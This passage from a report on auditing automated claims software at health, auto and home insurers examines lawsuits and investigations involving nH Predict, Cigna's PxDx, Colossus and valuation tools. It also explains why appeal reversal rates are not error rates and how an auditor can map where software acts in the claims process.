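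InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the judge granted UnitedHealth's request for more time to collect the records, some of them nearly nine years old. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) of September 1 shows that she also let the company amend its answer and moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to October 14. The new defense relies on the filed rate doctrine, which generally prevents people from suing over a price that a regulator has accepted. This matters because *Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes one measure of damages as the extra premium that members paid for a kind of review they did not get. As of early September, the court had not certified a class, so the named plaintiffs could not yet sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court also had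 not ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

### The same software at Humana

naviHealth also worked for Humana, and *Barrows v. Humana*, filed in Kentucky in December 2023, makes similar allegations about the same software. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) sets them out. The plaintiffs say that Humana's reviewers could not depart from the prediction without facing discipline or dismissal, and that staff refused patients' requests to see their nH Predict reports.

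The complaint's most specific allegation is that Humana refused to cover the same care for Sharon Merkley seven times in 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal. After another hospital stay, she allegedly received five more denials. If this is accurate, the software may have had little to do with the repeated denials, which were the worst part of her experience. An insurer needs a rule that an appeal decision stays in force unless the patient's condition changes, and Humana apparently either had no such rule or didn't follow it. An examiner who sampled individual denials would probably see only one of the seven, so examiners should sample patients as well as decisions.

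Humana calls the allegations "categorically false". In the parties' *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), it says that physicians made every denial individually, using only Medicare's coverage criteria, and that nobody used nH Predict for at least one of the named plaintiffs. An insurer that records which software handled each claim could settle that last point quickly.

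In August 2025 the Kentucky court dismissed four claims and let four proceed: breach of contract, breach of the implied duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud. Medicare normally requires patients to finish a long appeals process before they sue. The court excused the plaintiffs from this requirement, partly because Humana allegedly kept issuing new denials and paid most claims that reached an administrative law judge, so that almost nobody could finish. The court had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so its ruling doesn't confirm them. Under the schedule the parties proposed, they would still be arguing about class certification in late December 2026.

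### Why a 90% reversal rate is not an error rate

The plaintiffs in both suits allege that patients win about 90% of their appeals. In *Lokken* they call this a "90% error rate", and many news stories and social media posts have repeated the phrase. Potter points out that the figure covers only denials that patients appealed. He reports that the plaintiffs allege only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

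Those two figures establish little about how often an insurer wrongly denies claims. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, patients appeal 0.2% of them, and 18 of the 20 appeals succeed. We don't know whether the other 9,980 denials were right. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the others were right, to 99.98%, if none were.

The error rate for all decisions is different again because it includes approvals. Even if all 10,000 denials were wrong and all the approvals were right, the rate across all 100,000 decisions would be 10%.

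A reversal also doesn't always mean the original denial was wrong. The patient may have become sicker since the denial, or the appeal may include records the first reviewer didn't have. An insurer may also reverse a denial because a hearing would cost more than the care, which is close to what the *Barrows* plaintiffs say Humana did. Repeated denials also distort the count, because a patient like Merkley could account for several reversals.

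A 90% reversal rate is still a serious warning and gives an examiner good reason to investigate, because it suggests that the insurer's initial decisions do badly on review. The next step is to have qualified reviewers re-decide a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

### What Senate investigators found in insurers' files

The lawsuits have so far made few internal documents public. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. The subcommittee's majority staff wrote it under a Democratic chairman who had criticized the companies, so its interpretations deserve some caution, but the denial rates come from the insurers' own data.

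UnitedHealthcare's figures show how an overall rate can hide a large change. They cover prior authorization requests from its Medicare Advantage members.

| Type of request | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The denial rate for skilled nursing rose ninefold, but the overall rate barely changed because post-acute care makes up a small share of all requests. At the time, Medicare collected only the overall rate.

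The figures show that denials for skilled nursing rose sharply around the time naviHealth took over those requests, but new reviewers, stricter criteria or new software could each have caused the increase. The evidence doesn't establish that nH Predict was the cause, though the Minnesota court's 2026 order comes close to attributing the increase to it. The rates are for requests to enter a facility, while the *Lokken* suit is mainly about ending stays early. The 22.7% also covers rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the software. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 did describe a coordinator using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient was still in the hospital, but UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

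The minutes of a UnitedHealthcare committee provide better evidence about a different system. In early 2021 the company tested an "auto authorization model" that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. During the test, reviews were faster and denials increased. According to the minutes, the extra denials resulted from evidence against approval that earlier reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the next month.

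That explanation could be correct, since software that points a nurse to the right page of a chart may well uncover good reasons to deny a request. But the same result would appear if the software drew attention to unfavorable evidence and reviewers, working faster, stopped looking for anything else. To distinguish these explanations, the company needed to have independent reviewers decide the same requests without the software, and to check for missed reasons to approve as well. The published extracts from the minutes don't mention such a test.

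CVS's documents are the clearest example of a problem with settings. CVS tested a model it had built to "Maximize Approvals" for inpatient admissions and found that the model approved too many cases that CVS thought it should deny. These "Mistake" approvals, as the company labeled them, were ten times as common for post-acute care as for acute hospital admissions. As with the warranty model that copied a company's past repairs, this finding depends on whether the standard was right. If CVS's reviewers had been too strict about post-acute care, some of those approvals were correct.

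CVS had a strong financial reason to prefer the strict standard. In an October 2022 presentation, it estimated that automatically approving as many as 174,000 initial reviews would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. Its 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. These figures cover all of its lines of business. At those averages, wrongly approving one more admission would cost the company as much as it would save by automating about 145 reviews. CVS says that its technologies could not issue final denials and that it did not direct reviewers to base their decisions on the output.

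The subcommittee found no evidence of how much software contributed to denials at Humana. The company's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after it gave reviewers training that stressed the cost of those hospitals and suggested ways to explain denials. A lead medical director had earlier recommended changes to letter templates that would help "uphold a denial on appeal". People following instructions can produce the same rise in denials that critics attribute to algorithms, so an auditor shouldn't assume that software caused it.

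The strongest newer evidence comes from two 2026 reports by the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley summarized them in letters to the three insurers, published in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal). Humana denied 72% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. Its denial rate for skilled nursing rose from 6.3% in 2022 to 13.5% by June 2024. According to the letter to Humana, patients or providers later got almost all of those skilled nursing denials overturned. If "almost all" refers to every denial, not just those appealed, this is much stronger evidence of error than the 90% figure in the lawsuits.

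The Inspector General could not explain why some insurers' rates were so much higher than their peers', and the senators cite no finding that AI was responsible. The senators asked the companies for records by July 28, 2026, including the number of patients who won an appeal and then received another notice ending their coverage. That number would help test the *Barrows* allegation across the whole company.

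### Cigna's PxDx and the 1.2-second review

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is much simpler than nH Predict. It checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on a bill against a list of acceptable pairs. If the pair isn't on the list, the system sends the claim for denial. A Cigna physician then signs the denial, because the company's plans and many state laws require a doctor to make decisions on medical necessity.

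ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records it obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with about 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

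The 1.2-second average is slightly misleading, since nobody read a claim in that time. A doctor who selects 50 denials and approves them together spends about a minute on the whole batch without considering any patient individually. Forcing doctors to wait 30 seconds before signing would raise the average but wouldn't improve the review. An auditor should therefore ask for the size of each batch and a log of which files the doctor opened.

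Cigna says that PxDx is not AI and that it uses long-established technology to pay routine claims faster. It also says that the tool does not deny anyone care because it applies only after treatment, but a denied claim can still leave the patient with the bill. Whether the tool counts as AI matters less than Cigna suggests. Insurers could leave fixed-rule software like PxDx out of the NAIC's survey, and an audit limited to machine learning would also miss it.

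Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, but let others continue. The plans required a medical director to decide medical necessity, and the judge did not accept Cigna's argument that the PxDx process met that requirement. As in *Lokken*, the plaintiffs' best argument came from the insurer's own description of its process. The court has not decided how many denials were wrong. Some of the code pairs may well describe care that the plans don't cover, but Cigna would still have failed to investigate before refusing to pay.

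### Allstate's settings for Colossus

Regulators examined claims software long before the current wave of AI. Colossus, then sold by Computer Sciences Corporation, helps auto insurers value injuries. An adjuster enters the injuries, the treatment and any lasting disability. The program applies thousands of rules to score the injury's severity, then converts the score to a dollar range for the settlement. The adjuster uses that range when negotiating.

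The conversion to dollars is the vulnerable step. Insurers "tune" Colossus for each region with a set of past claims, and the choice of claims affects every later valuation. Suppose an insurer uses ten settlements for the same neck injury, nine at $20,000 and one at $120,000. The average is $30,000. If the insurer leaves out the large settlement as unusual, the average falls to $20,000, and future claimants with that injury may receive offers a third lower. This can happen without any change to the program's medical rules, even if every adjuster follows instructions.

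In 2010, Allstate settled a multistate examination in which New York took a leading part. The regulators found that Allstate had tuned the Colossus software inconsistently across claims regions and overseen it unevenly. They did not conclude that the company had systematically underpaid injured people. Allstate paid $10 million and agreed to nationwide changes, including more uniform tuning, closer oversight and notice to claimants that it might use the software.

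This is the closest precedent for a market conduct examination of an AI system. Examiners could show that the settings were inconsistent by comparing regions, without deciding what any injury was worth. Proving underpayment would have required a fair value for each claim, and no invoice establishes the value of pain and suffering. *Low Ball*, a 2012 Consumer Federation of America report that drew on the experience of a former claims manager who had worked with Colossus, described how insurers could lower offers by leaving high settlements out of the tuning data. Evidence of this practice would be in the list of excluded claims and the reasons for each exclusion, which an ordinary claim file doesn't contain.

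### Deductions in total-loss valuations

When a car costs more to repair than it is worth, the insurer usually owes its actual cash value, roughly what the owner would have paid for a similar car just before the crash. Insurers buy valuation reports from software vendors. The vendor's program takes the car's model, age, mileage, options and condition, finds similar cars for sale nearby and adjusts their prices to estimate the car's value. An adjuster generally bases the offer on that estimate.

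In reports that Progressive bought from the vendor Mitchell, the program reduced the advertised prices of comparable cars by a disputed "projected sold adjustment", on the assumption that buyers negotiate. If similar cars are listed at $20,000 and the adjustment is 5%, the owner gets $1,000 less. The plaintiffs argue that most dealers now set prices online and rarely bargain. They also allege that Mitchell left out sales at the full advertised price when it calculated the typical discount, which would overstate the discount. Progressive defends the adjustment as a fair estimate of what cars sell for.

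If the allegation about excluded sales is right, the fault resembles the one in Colossus, because someone chose data that pushed every result down. Unlike with Colossus, owners could see the deduction as a line in the valuation report, so lawyers could collect reports from many customers and compare them.

The legal results are mixed. Progressive agreed in 2025 to pay $48 million to settle a New York case, but in July of that year the federal appeals courts for the Third and Seventh Circuits reversed decisions that had allowed class actions against the company. The policies promised actual cash value but did not specify how to calculate it, so an owner whose report contained a bad deduction might still have received a fair total, and each owner would have to prove otherwise. In 2024, a Ninth Circuit panel was more receptive to a suit against State Farm over a similar deduction, because the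 plaintiffs argued that Washington's insurance rules prohibited it outright.

An auditor faces the same choice of standard. If a state rule forbids unsupported deductions, every file that contains one fails, and the auditor can easily count the failures. If the insurer's only duty is to pay the car's value, the auditor must value each car independently. Both results are worth reporting, because a regulator can act on an improper method without proving what each customer lost.

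### Race and claims scrutiny at State Farm

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, the alleged harm is delay and extra work, so an audit that tested only payments would miss it. Two Black homeowners in Illinois sued in December 2022, alleging that State Farm screened claims for fraud with automated tools that relied on behavioral and housing data correlated with race. The tools would produce a score or flag, and staff might then ask for more documents or send an investigator.

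The plaintiffs relied on evidence from outside the company, a survey of about 800 State Farm homeowners in the Midwest. Black respondents were 39% more likely than white respondents to report that they had to submit extra paperwork, and their claims tended to take longer. A survey can't show that a model caused these differences, because the two groups may have had different kinds of losses, and adjusters could have treated them differently without any software. State Farm denies discriminating and argued that the plaintiffs had not connected the disparity to a specific policy.

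In September 2023 a federal judge let one claim under the Fair Housing Act proceed and dismissed the others. The surviving claim alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification, which can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. The ruling established only that the allegations were plausible. Testing them would require the fraud scores, the reasons for each referral, the requests that followed, and data on customers' race, which insurers often don't collect.

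### Where the faults arose

No court or regulator in these cases has found that a model's estimates were wrong, partly because nobody has had to prove it. The contract suits depend on who made the decision, and the Allstate examination was about consistency. Wrong estimates are also harder to prove than bad settings or pressure on staff, because an investigator needs the correct outcome for many individual claims. Bad settings and pressure show up in documents that companies already keep, such as tuning records, targets and training slides. An auditor with limited time should probably request those first, but shouldn't conclude from the lack of proven model errors that models rarely make them.

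The effects of several of the faults also depend on one another. A length-of-stay estimate that is too short does limited damage if physicians freely overrule it, as does a 1% target if the estimate is generous. The table gives the most likely source of each failure on the present evidence.

| Case | Failure | Status | Likely source | Revealing record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lokken* (UnitedHealth) | Prediction replaced individual review | Alleged, denied | Staff management; model untested | Staff targets; predicted dates beside denial dates |
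| *Barrows* (Humana) | Same, plus new denials after won appeals | Alleged, denied | Staff management and appeals process | Each patient's full history of denials and appeals |
| Senate report, UnitedHealthcare | Ninefold rise in skilled nursing denial rate | Rise documented, cause unknown | Unclear | Denial rates by type of facility; committee minutes |
| Senate report, CVS | Model judged by a standard that may have been too strict | Documented, error not shown | Settings | Model test results; savings estimates |
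| Senate report, Humana | Training and templates favored denials | Documented, error not shown | Staff management | Training slides; letter templates |
| *Kisting-Leung* (Cigna) | Doctors signed denials in batches, unread | Alleged, disputed | Staff management | Sign-off times; batch sizes; file access logs |
| Allstate's Colossus | Inconsistent tuning and oversight | Settled in 2010 | Settings | Tuning data for each region; excluded claims |
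| Progressive total-loss suits | Unjustified deduction from car prices | Alleged; New York case settled | Settings and choice of data | Adjustment line in valuation reports |
| *Huskey* (State Farm) | More scrutiny of Black homeowners' claims | Alleged, denied | Model suspected, not shown | Customer survey; fraud scores and referrals |

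## Which failures matter most

The lawsuits and investigations involve very different harms, from lost weeks of rehabilitation to a disputed deduction from the value of a car. An auditor can't test for all of them equally thoroughly, and a plain error rate doesn't help much in choosing among them, because it counts a late letter and a wrongly refused scan as one failure each. It is more useful to ask how much one failure harms the claimant, how many claims it can affect, whether the claimant will notice, and whether a later payment can undo the harm.

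The order below gives the most weight to harm that money can't repair, then to harm that can spread widely without anyone noticing.

| Failure, most serious first | Harm per event | Claims it can reach | Does the claimant notice? | Can later payment undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial of urgent care or a large loss | Very high | Usually few | The denial, yes; the error, often not | Often not |
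| Systematic underpayment | Low to moderate | Very many | Rarely | Yes |
| False statement that makes someone drop a claim | As high as a denial | Unknown | Rarely | Only if the insurer can find the person |
| Unequal treatment | Varies | A whole group | Almost never | In part |
| Delay | Low, except for urgent needs | Many | Yes | Usually |
| Defective notice | Usually low | Many | Rarely | Usually |

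### The case for this order

Wrongful denial of urgent care comes first because a reversal may come too late to help the patient. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), describes a patient with endometrial cancer whose insurer refused a CT scan. Her provider got the denial reversed five weeks after the first request. The physicians who reviewed the case found that her doctors needed the scan to stage the cancer and choose a treatment, and that the original request had contained enough evidence. Henry, in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, quotes a similar finding that longer waits for a rehabilitation hospital are associated with less recovery of function after brain injuries.

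Many patients give up before a denial can be reversed. *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?* (Shryock, 2026) reports a survey in which 62% of the 273 people who had faced a delay, denial or medication restriction said they gave up on care. The survey deserves caution because a company that sells prior authorization software commissioned it and didn't say how it recruited people.

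Systematic underpayment ranks second. It is easier to repair, because the insurer can recalculate and send checks, but it can affect nearly every claim a program handles, and few claimants can detect it. The homeowner who received $6,500 for her burst pipe instead of $8,000 had no second estimate to compare it with.

A false statement about coverage can cost a policyholder as much as a wrongful denial. If a chatbot tells the homeowner that her policy excludes all water damage, she may drop the claim, leaving no denial on the insurer's record and no decision for her to appeal. This failure ranks third only because there is so little evidence of how often it happens, and it could reasonably rank second. An auditor should move it up for any insurer whose chatbot answers coverage questions before people file.

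Unequal treatment is hard to rank because it can take the form of any other failure. If a model wrongly denies more claims from one group, those denials already belong at the top. The rest ranks fourth, such as the extra paperwork alleged against State Farm, which takes up people's time even when the insurer pays in full. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* found a denial rate of 2.11% for households earning under $30,000 and 1.02% for those earning $100,000 or more. A patient sees only her own denial, so detecting such a gap requires data on thousands of claims. Billing errors account for part of the gap, so it doesn't prove that insurers discriminated.

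Delay and defective notices rank last because insurers can usually correct them, and claimants at least notice delay. But a letter that omits appeal rights can hide a more serious failure. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) cites a survey in which only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert.

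### How the order changes by line of insurance

In health insurance, delay of urgent care should rank with wrongful denial. A plan that takes five weeks to approve a cancer scan does the same harm as one that refuses the scan and then approves it five weeks later. Delay in paying a bill after treatment mostly hurts the provider's cash flow, so it can stay near the bottom of the ranking.

For total-loss auto claims, underpayment probably matters most. The main dispute is usually over what the car was worth, and one vendor's program may value most of an insurer's wrecked cars. The original order suits homeowners insurance fairly well, although delay ranks higher when a family can't live in the house or rain is coming through the roof.

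Complaints also differ by line of insurance. The Texas Department of Insurance lists denial first among common health complaints for 2024, but fourth among property and casualty complaints, after claim handling, delays and low offers.

### The cost of silent failures

This table uses the earlier example of an insurer that closes 100,000 homeowners claims a year and wrongly denies 2,000 of them. The other rates are also invented, and the cost of late payment assumes 5% annual interest on $8,000 for 20 days.

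| Failure | Claims affected | Loss per claim | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial | 2,000 (2%) | $8,000 | $16 million |
| Underpayment | 30,000 (30%) | $250 | $7.5 million |
| Claim dropped after a false statement | 500 (0.5%) | $8,000 | $4 million |
| Payment 20 days late | 10,000 (10%) | $22 | $220,000 |

If 1% of the 2,000 wrongly denied homeowners appeal and all of them win, 20 people recover $160,000. The insurer keeps the other $15.84 million. The underpayment may prompt almost no complaints, since few people will dispute $250 they don't know they are owed.

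Wrongful denial costs more than underpayment here only because of the rates at which the two occur. If the insurer wrongly denied fewer than 938 claims, a little under 1%, underpayment would cost more in total. Under the 7% benchmark, an examiner who recalculated the payments would find errors in 30% of them and presume a general business practice, but the costlier wrongful denials, at 2%, would pass.

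An auditor should multiply a failure's yearly loss by the time it is likely to last, which depends mainly on whether anyone notices it. If complaints led the insurer to fix the denials after three months, they would cost $4 million. The underpayment is silent, so it could easily continue for four years and cost $30 million.

Complaint records are biased toward failures that people can see. In an analysis of NAIC data reported by Claims Journal (2025), delays (22.2%) and unsatisfactory settlements or offers (12.2%) were the leading claims issues in 2024. People do challenge some low offers, presumably the very low ones. Neither discrimination nor misrepresentation is among the ten most common reasons listed in an older NAIC table, *Reasons Why Closed Confirmed Consumer Complaints Were Reported* (2019). A regulator that uses complaints to choose which insurers to examine will tend to find slow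 ones.

### The newest appeal and reversal figures

KFF has compiled most of the public data on appeals. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers all Medicare Advantage insurers. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), also from KFF, has newer figures from the first year of a federal disclosure rule, but only for the largest insurers. Both reports cover decisions made before treatment. The last row below covers bills after treatment, in Affordable Care Act (ACA) plans sold on HealthCare.gov.

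| Program and decision | Year | Share denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that reversed the denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, all insurers | 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, non-urgent prior authorization, six largest insurers | 2025 | 12% | Not given | 67% |
| ACA plans, non-urgent prior authorization, eight largest insurers | 2025 | 18% | Not given | 43% |
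| ACA plans, in-network bills | 2024 | 19% | About 0.3% | About 34% |

The two Medicare Advantage rows cover different insurers and requests, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% doesn't mean that appeals became harder to win. Only 5% of the reasons that ACA insurers gave for denying bills concerned medical necessity, and many concerned problems such as duplicate bills or missing information, so denied bills probably merit an appeal less often than denied requests.

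In 2024, appeals again reversed slightly under 10% of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials, compared with about 0.1% of denials for ACA bills.

### The selection problem

People who appeal are not a random sample of people with denials, partly because of cost. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appeals cost roughly half the revenue at stake. An appeal is then worthwhile only if the provider has a better than even chance of winning, so providers will drop their weaker cases. As a result, even an insurer that seldom makes mistakes could lose most of the appeals against it.

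The best evidence of the gap between reversal rates and error rates comes from a 2022 review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, which drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts and physicians reviewed the eligible denials and estimated that 13% of denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF found that more than 80% of appeals succeeded in the same year. Using the reversal rate as an error rate would have overstated the share of wrongful denials about sixfold. Part of the gap may come from appeals that succeeded on records the insurer had not seen when it denied the request.

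The review also found that insurers had not reversed about ten of every 13 wrong denials within three months. The wrong denials they did reverse in that time made up only 3% of all denials.

A reversal rate can also be lower than the error rate. Suppose the homeowners insurer wrongly denies 2,000 claims and correctly denies 8,000, so 20% of its denials are errors. If only 20 wrongly denied homeowners appeal and all of them win, the reversal rate is 100%. If another 180 people whose claims were correctly denied also appeal and lose, the rate falls to 10%. The insurer made the same decisions in both cases, so the reversal rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the error rate.

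Reversal rates also depend on who hears the appeal. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may encourage the plan to review denials more carefully. ACA plans have no automatic outside review, and enrollees requested one for only about 4% of upheld denials. An insurer that repeats its mistakes on appeal can therefore report a low reversal rate.

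Comparing services by their reversal rates is just as risky. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that 19 insurers lost 95% of appeals over admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. That figure covers only appealed denials, and the senators' statement that patients overturned "almost all" of Humana's denials probably does too. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that the insurers lost 36% of appeals over long-term care hospitals. But patients appealed only 18% of the skilled nursing denials, compared with about a third of the hospital denials. Appeals therefore reversed about 17% of all skilled nursing denials and 12% of all long-term hospital denials, a much smaller difference. Insurers also denied 65% of the hospital requests,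 compared with 12% of the skilled nursing requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

Reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation denials ranged from 14% to 86%, according to the American Hospital Association. An auditor should sample denials at both ends of that range, because a low rate could mean that the insurer decided carefully the first time or that it rarely admits mistakes.

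### Wrongful approvals and missed fraud

Insurers argue that leniency also raises premiums for other customers, and they have some evidence. Prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, according to KFF. HHS OIG's *Nearly All Skilled Nursing Services Provided by Pinnacle Multicare Nursing and Rehabilitation*, an audit of a single nursing center, recommended a refund of $31.2 million for services that didn't meet Medicare's requirements. The insurers' trade group AHIP complained that the 2026 reports on denials ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of post-acute care, according to MedCity News (2026).

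Federal officials say their trial of AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare can reduce fraud and contain costs. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports that some doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous".

An audit should cover wrongful approvals, but give them lower priority than wrongful denials. If the homeowners insurer wrongly approved 1% of its claims at $8,000 each, it would lose $8 million a year. Spread over 2 million policyholders, that is $4 each, whereas a wrongly denied homeowner bears the whole $8,000. People buy insurance to avoid such concentrated losses. Insurers also have their own reasons to look for overpayments, so a regulator's time is better spent on the errors that save insurers money.

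An auditor who ignored wrongful approvals would give a perfect score to a model that paid every claim. Overpayments and underpayments need separate totals, because overpaying one customer does not make up for underpaying another.

Missed fraud involves a similar tradeoff. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It catches 800 frauds and sends 4,950 honest claimants to investigators. Investigating that many honest claimants may be acceptable if each gets a short phone call, but not if each goes three months without payment.

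### When one failure is enough

A percentage benchmark suits failures that are common, minor and repairable, such as late acknowledgments, defective letters that leave appeal rights intact, and small payment errors that include both overpayments and underpayments. Any large claims department will make some of these errors, so the useful test is whether it makes too many.

An auditor should investigate even a single wrongful denial of urgent care, a chatbot's false statement about coverage, or a new denial of care that the patient has just won on appeal. The auditor doesn't have to prove a general business practice first. Under a 7% benchmark, an insurer could wrongly refuse seven of every hundred cancer scans before anyone presumed such a practice.

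A single error built into software also calls for investigation, even when the amount is small. HHS OIG's 2022 sample included a $108 physical therapy bill that an insurer had denied because its system showed an in-network provider as out of network. The system should have sent the bill to staff for manual review. When HHS OIG asked for the file, the insurer discovered the fault and reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests. One such bill in a sample of 250 is an error rate of 0.4%, which would not exceed any percentage benchmark.

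The auditor can report a rate of underpayment, but should also look for a faulty setting as soon as two files contain the same unexplained deduction or the errors all favor the insurer.

Neither approach works for unequal treatment, which can't be seen in a single file and can exist even when the overall error rate is low. The trigger should be a gap between groups that differences in their claims don't explain. In the skilled nursing data, insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests from nursing home residents and 11% from everyone else. Residents already receive some care where they live, which might justify part of the difference. HHS OIG recommended that Medicare's administrators investigate the difference.

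## Finding where AI acts in the claims process and getting the records

Before testing for any of these failures, an auditor has to find the software that could cause them. The auditor maps every point where software affects a claim, classifies the software's output at each point as advice or a decision, defines the set of claims each system affected, and then requests records. The map should include fixed-rule programs like Cigna's PxDx, whether or not the insurer calls them AI.

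### Mapping one claim

A good way to build the map is to retrace a few closed claims from notice to payment with the staff who handled them, asking what appeared on the screen at each step and where it came from. The map for the burst pipe claim might look like this.

| Step | Software | What happens to its output | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Chatbot answers a coverage question | Homeowner relies on it; no employee sees it | Deciding, in effect |
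| Routing | Fraud model scores the claim | A score above the threshold sends it to an investigator | Deciding for the referral, advisory for coverage |
| Evidence | Document reader extracts the invoice | Adjuster sees a summary | Advisory |
| Coverage | Recommender proposes payment or denial | Adjuster approves or changes it | Advisory |
| Payment | Estimating program calculates the amount | Paid automatically up to $5,000; adjuster reviews the rest | Deciding up to $5,000, advisory above |
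| Letter | Language model drafts the explanation | Adjuster edits and sends it | Advisory |

One program can fall into both classes, or move from one to the other. The document reader is advisory as long as an adjuster is meant to check its summary against the invoice. If the insurer later sends the summary directly to a program that denies claims, no adjuster checks it first, and the auditor should treat the two programs as one deciding system.

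The insurer's inventory of its AI systems is a useful start but may be out of date. Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating firm AM Best told regulators in August how this happens. A trial goes well, more people start using the tool, and the company realizes only later that it never updated the process around the tool. His talk is in the NAIC's meeting materials, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). An auditor can check the inventory against payments to software vendors and the list of accounts that can change a claim record.

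Those account permissions matter most for agents. Imsirovic cited a UK government review of more than 177,000 agent tools, which found that the number of servers able to execute payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. The review covered the whole economy, and he said insurers' agents were mostly in early trials. But an inventory that lists only an agent's name and purpose won't show when someone gives the agent the power to pay claims.

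### Defining the claims and checking the list

Suppose version 3 of the document reader ran from March 1 to June 10. The auditor wants a list of every claim on which it produced an output or crashed between those dates, including approvals and claims where the adjuster overruled the recommendation. A list of claims closed between those dates would be wrong, because the reader might process an invoice in May for a claim that closes in August. The list also needs a separate row for each decision on a claim, since one version may handle the first decision and another the appeal.

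The insurer usually produces the list of claims, so the auditor should check it against records the insurer keeps for other purposes. Matching total payments to the accounting ledger will reveal missing paid claims but not missing denials, because a denied claim often has no payment to match. Suppose the homeowners insurer lists 10,000 denials for the year, but its mailing system sent 10,600 denial letters. If 400 of the extra letters were second copies, the other 200 need an explanation. The insurer may have recorded those claims as withdrawn.

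The auditor can also check that each complaint, appeal and lawsuit is on the list, and that the number of outputs in each program's log matches it. The list would still miss the 500 homeowners who dropped their claims after a chatbot's false statement if the insurer never opened files for them. An auditor can find them only in the chat logs.

### The NAIC's questionnaire

In 2026, regulators renamed their questionnaire on insurers' AI from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. It adds to the existing examination handbooks but does not replace any of them. Version 5.0, in the NAIC's August 31 meeting materials, has four optional exhibits.

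| Exhibit | What it asks the insurer |
|---|---|
| A | How many AI systems it uses in each area of the business, how many models directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact, and an inventory with each model's use and risk level |
| B | How it governs AI, including whether a person is in the loop, how it finds errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced a system |
| C | For each high-risk model: version, launch date, vendor, degree of automation, limitations, last test date and any action taken against the insurer over the model |
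| D | Which of 25 categories of data the model uses, from aerial imagery to voice analysis, and where the data came from |

Exhibit A lists claims software in several rows. An auditor who asks only for the "claims" row could miss the chatbot listed under customer service, the fraud model, and everything a health insurer uses for prior authorization.

The supplement's definitions leave a bigger gap. They distinguish systems that automate a decision, systems that augment one by suggesting an answer, and systems that support a person with information but suggest nothing. Only the first two count as having a direct consumer impact. A document reader that drops the second page of an invoice is a support system, so the insurer could properly leave it out of the direct-impact columns, though it would still be in the total count of systems. An "AI model" must also learn from data, so the model counts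 exclude fixed rules. An auditor should ask about document readers, summarizers and rule-based denials by name.

Exhibit C has a similar weakness, because the insurer decides which models are high-risk. The insurer should consider materiality, which the draft defines by the dollar amount that would change an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. The $7.5 million a year in underpayments from the earlier example would matter to the 30,000 homeowners even if it didn't affect a large insurer's solvency.

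### The twelve-state pilot

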